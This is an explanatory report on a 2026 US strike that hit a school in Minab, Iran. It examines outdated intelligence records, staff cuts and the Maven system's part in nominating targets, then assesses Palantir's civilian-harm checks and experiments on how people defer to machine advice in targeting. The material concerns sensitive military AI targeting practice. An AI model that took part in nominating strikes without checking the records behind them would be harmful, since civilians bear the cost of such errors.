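Critics of the Trump administration emphasise its cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Harici writes that Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one before the war. Erfan writes that the cuts removed about 90 percent of such staff across the whole department, leaving fewer than 20, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

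Wes Bryant, who led civilian-harm assessments at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists stopped when Hegseth shrank it, although the lists were well known in the Pentagon to be out of date. Stopping this work could have mattered more than the age warnings, because a no-strike entry for the school would have been much harder to bypass than a notice about old data.

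However, the cuts did not create the false record, which had been wrong for years before Hegseth took office. The analyst wrote the note in 2019, and nobody had corrected the official entry by the time of the cuts. A full team might also have missed the school, particularly with thousands of sites to cover. But the cuts probably removed a safeguard, because specialists in identifying which civilians use a place would have had a better chance of finding a school with a public website than analysts who had to finish a target list.

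American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, after an order in late February for an extensive assault, according to Erfan. An Airwars analysis cited by the Associated Press found that the attackers hit more targets in the opening days than in the first days of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. This pace fits CNN's account of why commanders bypassed the warnings, but it cannot explain why nobody corrected the record between 2019 and 2025, when there was no such hurry. The US official who defended the inquiry told Cohen that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

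AI's role in the strike is the most contested. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify its top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. In September, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, in which officials familiar with the inquiry said it had found heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and compressed schedules.

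Other insiders reject this emphasis. In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's chief executive does not know whether or how Claude helped select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

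These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People classified the building as military, failed to correct the record and approved the strike. If Bloomberg is right, Maven used that classification and proposed the site as a target. Without Maven, the false record would still have been in the database, and planners might have chosen the site themselves. But they would have had fewer targets ready on the first day, and somebody might have had time to check a low-priority building before it was struck. Petraeus's point about the final decision doesn't settle the matter, because a person who approves a target after minutes of software-assisted work may have checked very little.

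Maven was apparently doing two jobs, and blaming either "AI" or "humans" also obscures this. It helped nominate targets, which made the list grow faster, and some staff trusted it to check the targets as well. A program can be good at nominating targets without being able to check them. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

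## Checks built into current targeting software

Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, offered checks on proposed targets before the Minab strike. The best documented is the Collateral Concern Check, which its engineers showed at an AI fair in Washington in 2025. Since Minab, Palantir and the Pentagon have added others that deal more directly with false records.

### A search around the target

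The Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for places where civilians might gather, such as schools, hospitals and housing. Palantir's engineers explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that the search always includes the no-strike list, and that the user chooses the radius, any other data to search, and how many times staff must run the check during the targeting process.

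Palantir acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date. Much of the information about civilians in a war zone is in news reports, aid workers' documents, photographs and social media posts, and nobody has time to review it all for every target. The company therefore offers optional AI that scans this material for signs of civilians. A user confirms or rejects each detection, and the check can then include the confirmed ones.

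The result depends heavily on the settings. Suppose the target is a rocket warehouse on the edge of a town. The no-strike list has one entry nearby, a clinic 240 metres away, added four years ago. The clinic has since moved to a house 90 metres from the warehouse, and its old building is empty. A school that opened last year 150 metres from the warehouse isn't on the list, but it is on an aid organisation's map.

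| Radius | Data searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | No-strike list | Nothing |
| 300 m | No-strike list | A clinic at 240 m, in fact empty |
| 200 m | No-strike list and the aid organisation's map | A school at 150 m |
| 200 m | The same, plus detections from recent video | The school, and a queue of people outside a house at 90 m, if an analyst confirms them |

The larger circle covers more than twice as much ground but returns only the old clinic, which is now empty. That result could do harm, because a planner might adjust the attack to spare the old clinic and put the new one at greater risk. Adding the aid organisation's map helps much more. The last search depends on how the analyst interprets a queue outside an ordinary house. If the analyst takes the people for fighters collecting weapons and rejects the detection, the check won't show the clinic.

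Suppose the warehouse holds flour and the rockets are somewhere else. All four searches give the same results as before, because they cover the neighbours and don't test whether the warehouse was identified correctly. The check is mainly a tool against collateral damage. It could reveal the mistake only if one of the data sets had an entry for the warehouse itself, or if the AI detected civilians inside it.

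### Warnings on the target list

Another Palantir program, Target Workbench, manages the list of targets. Each target moves across a board in stages, from identification through approval to the strike and the damage assessment. According to Palantir's product sheet, *Target Workbench* (2023), the board can show warnings about "the decay time of intelligence", meaning how quickly information goes out of date. It can also show nearby entries from the no-strike list, and it logs users' changes to each target.

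Software that warns when target information is old was on the market well before the Minab strike, in which commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings. A useful warning has to account for what the information describes. A report of a rocket launcher's position may be useless after an hour, while a bridge stays in place for decades. A building is harder to judge because its occupants and purpose can change completely while the structure stays the same.

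The map display relies on the same records, so it has a similar weakness. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* describes a screen that outlines possible targets in yellow and marks friendly troops and off-limits places, such as schools and hospitals, in blue. The colours are quick to read, but if the records list a school as a naval facility, the map will presumably outline it in yellow.

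### Changes to Maven after Minab

Most public accounts of what changed after the strike rely on Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026. According to The Yeshiva World, which draws on that reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The military has also brought more public information into targeting and strengthened the procedures for reviewing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

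Checks for inconsistent records and for how a building is used come much closer to catching misidentification than a search around the target does. In the flour warehouse example, an inconsistency check might find that the building is recorded in the target file as a rocket store but listed in a business directory as a mill. A check on the building's use might detect bakers' vans at the loading door every morning. Either finding would help show what the target is, and an analyst could follow it up with a few photographs.

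The Yeshiva World reports that Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself. The article does not give a reason for this limit, but there are good grounds for it. Many commands and other systems use the same entries, so if the software wrongly relabeled a missile base as a school, or a school as a missile base, the mistake would reach everyone who used the database. Requiring a person to approve each correction guards against such mistakes.

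A flag may protect a building only once. If Maven warns that a supposed naval facility looks like a school, and the strike cell drops it from the target list, the database still lists the building as a naval facility until somebody corrects the official entry. Another command can then nominate it a year later. The analyst's 2019 correction for Minab failed because it never reached the official entry.

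### Would the checks have caught the Minab error?

The Collateral Concern Check could have found the school only if the school was in the data it searched. The school seems to have had no entry on the no-strike list, so a search of that list alone would probably have missed it. A commercial map or a directory of schools might have included it.

Even then, an officer could have misunderstood the result. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the building stood less than 100 yards from the naval base. An officer who thought of the whole site as the base might have read "school nearby" as a reason to use a smaller warhead or attack at night. To prevent the strike, the software would have had to warn that two sources described the same building differently.

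The newer functions might have done that. An inconsistency check could have compared the official entry with the analyst's note, but only if somebody had first connected Maven to the tool that held the note. The check on civilian use would not have needed the note, because satellite images and the school's website showed that the building was a school. In a newsletter piece, *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, Van Roo sketches how a check for stale data might have examined the targeting file for this site. With recent images and public sources, such software would probably have given a warning.

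The flag might not have stopped the strike. If commanders bypassed the age warnings to save time, they could have bypassed this more specific warning too. The stricter review procedures may matter as much as the software if they require someone to resolve each flag before the target can go forward. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear deadly errors from outdated or incorrect intelligence.

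The changes could also make staff rely more on Maven. Before Minab, some reportedly believed that it flagged old intelligence, which it did not. Now it sometimes will, so they have more reason to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, even about errors that Maven can't detect. Many users are also new to the program. Their number rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

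### Recognising protected symbols

Australian forces had field-tested software that recognizes protected symbols before Lewis and Ilachinski's 2022 proposal to use it as an alert. Field trials are a better guide than a demonstration on clean photographs, but a force would most need to know how often the software found an emblem that was dirty, torn or at a sharp angle to the camera, and how often it reported one that wasn't there.

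Additional Protocol I and the corresponding customary law require attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Just Security's 2026 article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting software can now be taught to recognise protected emblems, and that the United States therefore falls short of its obligations by not requiring this. The Defense Department has no specific rule that its targeting algorithms must recognise aid workers, and no standard for measuring whether they do.

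The article also gives a reason why the software might add to the risk for aid workers. Developers train these systems mainly on combat footage. Aid groups travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups, all of which can resemble military activity. If the software has learned to recognise military convoys but not aid agencies' logos, it may suggest an aid convoy as a target. The article infers this gap from how the systems seem to work and does not report examining the training data.

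Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests in which an algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before using a system, commanders would have to confirm that it had been tested for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their region. The International Committee of the Red Cross would help set standards for the training data. The pass-or-fail tests would restrain software that nominates targets, whereas the alert in the 2022 proposal would warn a crew about a target that people had already chosen. A force could use the same recognition software for both.

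One objection is that an enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks. Just Security replies that this crime would not cancel the attacker's duty to protect real civilians. That is true, but a force that met many false emblems would soon stop trusting the alert. An alert that prompts someone to investigate would handle this better than an automatic ban on attacking.

The legal argument is strongest for marked vehicles and buildings, such as the World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in Gaza in April 2024. The article also discusses the Kabul strike and a November 2023 strike near the Lebanese border that killed a grandmother and three granddaughters. In both, the victims had been loading water containers into a car. Emblem recognition would not have protected an unmarked family car, and the article acknowledges that it is only a first step.

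### How well the software recognises objects

Every check that uses images depends on the software identifying objects correctly. The figures still in circulation are discouraging. Livingstone's article, which Air Force Times also carried, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent.

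Those figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and the software has probably improved since. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war with Iran, so the public has no comparable figure for the version that helped select targets in that war.

An overall score for recognising objects would be a poor measure of a checking aid, because some objects are harder to recognise than others. Tanks are often camouflaged, and Matviyuk, who spoke to Livingstone about drones in Ukraine, said this was why automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets there. Software might do better with a red cross, which is meant to be seen, but children under trees could be as hard to find as a hidden tank.

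Suppose a program detects any one person in a courtyard 60 percent of the time, and three children are there. If it misses each child independently, it will detect at least one about 94 percent of the time. At 30 percent per child, it will still detect at least one about 66 percent of the time. But if all three are under the same tree, the program is likely to miss them all together, and its chance of flagging anyone may be little better than for one child. In Kabul, trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard.

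### Thousands of targets a day

David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, likes these tools but doubts that they suit a major war. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. Many would be plainly military, such as an invasion fleet or a general in a deeply buried command post with no civilians around, and he would not use the tools for those.

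A Defense Department official, speaking anonymously to the same magazine, replied that a fast war would be more dangerous for civilians. Chinese jamming could also send weapons off course and into civilian areas. The official thought the military should consider anything that could make such a war even slightly less of a humanitarian disaster.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Harper's conference audience that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. If an automatic check flagged one target in ten and an analyst needed half an hour to resolve each flag, 340 targets a day would create 17 hours of work, which three analysts could manage in eight-hour shifts. At 10,000 targets a day, the work would take 500 hours and require more than 60 analysts.

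Scale is therefore a much bigger problem for the people who follow up the flags than for the software. Deptula's examples, ships at sea and buried bunkers, would rarely raise a flag, which lightens the burden. The effort would go to buildings in towns, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians. His objection is stronger if almost every target is in a town, or if the enemy is about to fire and nobody has half an hour to follow up a flag.

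### What happens to the time saved

Supporters of the software expect it to make careful approval faster. Deptula recalled planners telling him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, partly because some targets required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Delay can also do harm. He described a night when the United States passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because of restrictive rules, and asked how many people had died as a result. If software can quickly show that no civilians are near a target, commanders can act sooner without taking a greater risk.

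Lauren Spink, a researcher at CIVIC, also thinks AI could help armed forces harm fewer civilians. But she sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to study who lives around a target. She pointed to a Washington Post investigation which found that Israel had used AI to generate new targets in Gaza after exhausting its prewar list. Israel reportedly also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each senior Hamas member, so AI was not the only reason for the death toll. The Israeli military says human analysts make the final decisions and follow the law.

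In the war with Iran, the US military seems to have used much of the time it saved to strike more targets. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven, according to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's findings. Stanley praised the number of targets struck as "data-centric warfare". In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that commanders were using these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that the people reviewing the targets had very little time. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

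The same software could have let the staff prepare 100 targets and use the rest of the usual time to check them. Whether they do so depends on what their commanders ask for. An officer can also delay a strike without software. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he held off because the fire wasn't doing much damage and the bombs might have killed civilians. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and dealt with the attackers more precisely.

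An older case shows how hard it is to measure the effect of AI on civilian deaths. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that early Maven software reduced harm after it arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures from a version published in The Intercept:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
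|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Deaths per strike rose as well as total deaths, so the larger number of strikes doesn't explain the whole increase. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, and strikes there no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. That change alone could explain the rise. Maven was also an early program for recognising objects in video, so the figures are weak evidence of what a dedicated checking aid would do.

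### Software that checks its own suggestions

Palantir's product sheet advertises help with finding and prioritising targets, as well as warnings about them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a Maven user selects a target detected by AI, compares the available weapons and orders the strike, all in one program. This raises the question of whether software that proposes a target is well placed to detect mistakes in it.

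Palantir's engineers reply that the AI informs a trained officer, who makes the decision. Building the check into the targeting software also puts the warning where the officer is already working and lets the check use everything in the file. A separate program might lack access to secret data, or nobody might open it. The analyst's note about the Minab school went unread partly because it was in a separate tool.

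*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, makes a good case that an officer who sees only a final recommendation, cannot inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgement. Feldstein adds that a design flaw can have outsized effects when one system combines so much of the intelligence.

A checking aid's independence depends mostly on its data, so separating it from the targeting software would not be enough. Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets, including 20 civilian buildings that its records wrongly list as military. A rival company's checking aid that reads the same records will probably find none of the 20. An aid built by the original company that compares each record with recent photographs and public maps might find 12. The open sources that the military added to Maven after Minab are valuable for this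 reason.

In the Collateral Concern Check, the user chooses the radius and most of the data sets, so a command in a hurry could choose a small radius and few sources, run the check as required and find nothing. The people who want a target approved should not also decide how hard to look for problems. A separate civilian-protection team could make those choices instead, if the command still had one.

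Using the same image recognition for both jobs also carries a risk. Shabibi describes a 2019 incident in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor told the American broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, Maven's detection of the vehicle put civilians in danger.

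Lewis, who co-wrote the 2022 proposal, is less concerned with whether a person or a machine makes the decision than with whether anyone checks it afterwards. He told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so companies don't supply them. Palantir may now see more demand, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes a new focus on civilian protection at the company. To find out whether such features work, researchers would need to know which strikes used them and what each target turned out to be. Just Security wants Congress to make the Pentagon disclose when targeting algorithms played a part in an incident that harmed civilians, including algorithms that only supported a human decision.

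## Experiments on whether people follow a machine's second opinion about a target

Without such records, the best evidence on how people respond to a checking aid comes from experiments with simulated targets. None reproduces a strike cell. In most, one person judges whether a target is hostile and sees a machine's opinion before or after answering. These experiments can still show when people believe a machine that contradicts them, and whether believing it makes them more accurate.

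### A device that recognises only friends

Some of the earlier experiments tested a device meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. Bryant (2009) describes the device in *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project. A unit on the rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The device shows "friend" if it receives a reply and "unknown" if it doesn't, in which case the person in the sights could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

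The probability that a person marked "unknown" is an enemy depends on who else is around. Suppose a village contains 50 enemy fighters and 50 friendly soldiers, and 40 of the friendly transponders work. The device will show "unknown" for 60 people, of whom 50, or 83 percent, are enemies. If there are also 100 villagers, who carry no transponders, the device will show "unknown" for 160 people, and only 31 percent of them will be enemies. The device performs equally well in both cases, but a soldier who has learned to treat "unknown" as "enemy" will shoot villagers in the second.

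Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, who worked on the Canadian project, used signal detection theory to tell whether people relied on such a device too much or too little. The theory splits performance into sensitivity, which is how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias, which is how readily the person fires when unsure. Researchers can calculate the best response bias from the share of enemies and how bad each mistake is, then compare it with what people do. If shooting a friend is three times as bad as sparing an enemy, for example, a soldier should fire only when the odds that the target is an enemy are better than 3 to 1. "Unknown" gives odds of 5 to 1 in the first village, which is enough, but only 5 to 11 in the second, where the soldier needs other evidence.

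In their experiment, people trusted the device more if they believed it was accurate, and relied on it more if they trusted it, but they were poor at estimating its reliability. Telling them the true reliability led them to trust and rely on the device appropriately. Heather Neyedli and colleagues then tested ways to display that reliability. According to Bryant, people told friends from enemies better when the display used a graphic that broke up as reliability fell. They also relied on the device more appropriately when the reliability and the identification appeared together rather than separately.

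These results suggest that a flag should come with a figure for how often such flags are right. The experimenters knew that figure because they had set it, but a force starting a new campaign would have to estimate it. The village example shows how quickly an estimate from one place can mislead soldiers in another.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003), twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight to different degrees. Their rifles were fitted with an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot. Neither significantly affected how many threats they missed, though an experiment with twelve people could easily fail to detect a modest effect.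 Using the aid did not slow the soldiers' reactions to any practical degree, which is encouraging for decisions made in seconds.

### Random advice about whether to fire

A checking aid would challenge a judgement already made, unlike the rifle device, which contributes to a soldier's first judgement. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied that situation with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight greyscale images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

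A robot then agreed or disagreed with them. It had introduced itself as fallible and told them that the decision was theirs. They did not know that it chose its answers at random. They answered and rated their confidence again, then decided whether to launch a missile. Each person did this twelve times without learning whether any answer was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
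|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on the missile when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the online experiment, people would have done better after a disagreement by tossing a coin.

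If people in the laboratory were as accurate before disagreements as they were overall, they would have started with 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones in every 100 disagreements. They changed 58 answers and ended with 54 right, so they would have abandoned about 38 right answers and corrected about 20 wrong ones. That means they accepted roughly 70 percent of the machine's correct objections and a little over half of its incorrect ones.

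People had some ability to tell the robot's good objections from its bad ones, so they were not simply obeying it. That ability probably came from remembering some images better than others. In the laboratory, people who kept their answers had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

Participants also had some reason to defer to the robot. The symbol had disappeared, so looking at the image for longer could not settle the question. Online participants rated the robot as more capable of the task than themselves. If it had been right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes had been independent of theirs, it would have been right in about five of every six disagreements, and they would have done better to defer to it. The experiment shows that people have little protection against a bad adviser when they can neither check its claims nor tell how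 reliable it is.

A strike cell often has more ways to check a target than Holbrook's participants had. It can replay a video, telephone an aid group or look at a newer photograph. Its situation is most like theirs when the drone has lost the vehicle, the recording is poor and there are two minutes left.

One result favours checking aids over software that nominates targets. Participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilian than when they had identified it as an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues think this shows that people took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. If real crews behave the same way, a warning against a strike would be somewhat more persuasive than advice to strike after a crew had decided to hold fire.

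The robot's appearance made little difference to how often people changed their answers. Online participants did so in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed "enemy" or "ally" in a text box.

### Identifying an aircraft and then getting advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task in which people could usually check the advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

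In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst gave an opinion after the participant had answered, and the participant could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so the rate must have been higher when it disagreed. The human analyst persuaded more people than the AI when the advisers were described as well tested, but the AI persuaded more when they were described as still in testing. People seem to have expected an AI still in testing to be better than a human analyst at the same stage.

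People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency weakened among those who knew more. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding. A brief introduction to a new targeting program could therefore make staff more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would, though the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

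The participants were also bad at the task, getting an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, even with no time limit. A trained analyst has more reason to reject advice than someone who is guessing, so results from the public may overstate how easily a professional would defer to the machine.

### The same test at West Point

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

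| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds right | 77% | 52% |
| Switched for a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched for an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Each figure is a share of all the rounds that Kahn and colleagues counted, not just of those in which the AI was wrong or those in which it was right. For wrong AI advice alone, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and views of AI.

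The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been tested, while the young civilians barely distinguished between the two descriptions. This fits the Canadian finding that people can use information about reliability if they have it, and suggests that some groups need more help using it than others.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less trustworthy. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so about 524 of those rounds should have included AI advice. The percentages are based on 516. But the advice was random, so in many of those rounds it must have matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were right and kept their answer when the AI agreed seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the 44 percent doesn't measure how often cadets ignored a correct objection, and the true rate could be higher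 or lower.

The study gives fairly good evidence that the cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but much weaker evidence about whether they accepted good advice. This weakness matters because ignoring a correct objection is the failure that would kill civilians.

### Why resisting bad advice is not enough

A cell may lose a real target if it yields to a wrong objection, or destroy a school if it ignores a right one. People can make both errors at once, so the errors aren't simply too much and too little trust, with the right amount somewhere in between. Suppose three cells each receive 100 correct objections and 100 mistaken ones.

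| How the cell responds | Correct objections accepted | Mistaken objections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Usually gives way | 80 | 80 |
| Usually carries on | 20 | 20 |
| Checks each objection first | 80 | 20 |

The first two cells differ only in response bias. A commander who tells staff to be more sceptical of software might make the first cell behave like the second, which would call off fewer strikes on real targets but hit more civilians. Telling them to trust it more would do the reverse. The third cell does better on both counts because it has greater sensitivity, which comes from evidence about the particular target. Kahn and colleagues likewise conclude that reducing one failure does not automatically reduce the other.

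The Vincennes shootdown shows how easily a third problem, never seeing the correct information, can be mistaken for distrust. Fogarty's inquiry found that the ship's combat system recorded the airliner's climb but did not label the aircraft civilian, and that the captain's adviser did not look at the altitude on his console. More trust in computers would have helped only if it had led him to look. The inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' description of the shootdown as a case in which the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

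### Before or after the person decides

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's gives them a chance to form an independent view, but they may not defend it. Holbrook's participants answered first and still deferred to the machine in most disagreements. The two drone experiments and the aircraft surveys presented the advice second, so they can't show whether presenting it first would have been better or worse.

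Holbrook and colleagues suggest that requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request, might reduce blind deference. They cite work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which interventions designed to make people think harder reduced overtrust in a machine that helped them plan healthy meals. A pause could suit a strike cell if time allows. Showing warnings only on request would suit it badly because people with no doubts would not ask for them, as with the image comparison reportedly available before the Minab strike.

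Participants in these experiments also had little commitment to their first answers, which they had given a few seconds earlier with no reputation at stake. The Kabul cell had spent eight hours building its case and had described it to a general. People in that position would probably yield to an objection less often than the laboratory figures suggest, whether the objection was right or wrong.

### Bare verdicts and reasons

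In a 2003 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, students searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

A general explanation of how software works can therefore make people more willing to listen to its advice without making them better at judging it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support the view that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

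Coaching people about their own trust may not help much. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that feedback meant to correct people's level of trust did not make them use automated advice more accurately, and did not add to the benefit of greater transparency about the advice.

The most promising reason to give a strike cell would be a fact about the target that somebody can check, such as the roof rack on the baker's van. The drone and aircraft experiments did not test this. Holbrook's robots gave verdicts without pointing to anything in the image. In the aircraft survey, the AI could have pointed out the shape of the tail, but it only named the aircraft as friendly or hostile. Adding such a pointer to the same test would take little work, and would show whether people accept more correct objections, fewer mistaken ones, or more of both.

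Whether people follow advice may also depend on its subject. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, found that participants often questioned whether a machine could understand right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody with a robot adviser described following it blindly, but people are not always good judges of what influenced them, and Holbrook's participants also had the final say and yielded to the machine anyway. Still, an officer might accept that software has found a mismatch between two vehicles while rejecting its opinion that a strike is wrong, so a flag would do better to point out a mismatch than to give a moral opinion.

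### An aid that also approves

The robot's agreement also made Holbrook's participants more confident, although that agreement was worthless. When they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on the 100-point scale if the robot agreed and fell by only eight or nine points if it disagreed.

A checking aid that displayed "no problems found" could have the same effect on a strike cell, even if the message was correct. For example, a swap detector could correctly report that the cell was still following the same car, when the cell had misidentified that car at the start.

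An aid that only gives warnings never explicitly approves a target, but people may still treat the absence of a warning as approval. The rifle device has a similar problem because "unknown" means only that no reply arrived, and soldiers have to decide what that implies. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the aircraft tests could not measure the mistakes people make when an aid fails to warn them, because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to reconsider.

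Improving the aid may increase this reliance. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An aid that is nearly always right gives its users little practice at noticing its mistakes. The Canadian results suggest that telling users what the aid checked and how often it misses that kind of error might reduce this reliance. None of these experiments tested such a statement when the aid had given no warning.

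### Volunteers, cadets and trained crews

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable substitute for military staff because they saw no reason to expect the two groups to perform an identification task differently. The later West Point results give reason to expect a difference, since the cadets did much better in practice and followed bad advice less often. *Leading the Convoy* also found that a military sample perceived a simulated situation differently from civilians and made different decisions.

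The cause of the difference at West Point is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may have helped, but they did not assign anyone to receive it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers from one course, and 72 percent were men, compared with 43 percent of the public sample.

Military training does not remove the influence of expectation either. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they were slightly more likely to identify friendly or neutral people as hostile, though the effect was only marginally significant. The reservists had no machine to advise them, so the experiment shows the kind of mistake an aid would have to correct, but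 not whether they would have followed its advice.

Cadets and reservists resemble the members of a strike cell more than online volunteers do, but they still worked alone. In a real cell, an analyst may believe a flag but fail to persuade a superior, or a commander may order everyone to accept the software's output. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams in the laboratory, partly to separate an individual's trust in a machine from the effect of such orders. They also want to repeat the work with experienced officers and with sergeants and other non-commissioned officers, whose training and experience differ from the cadets'.

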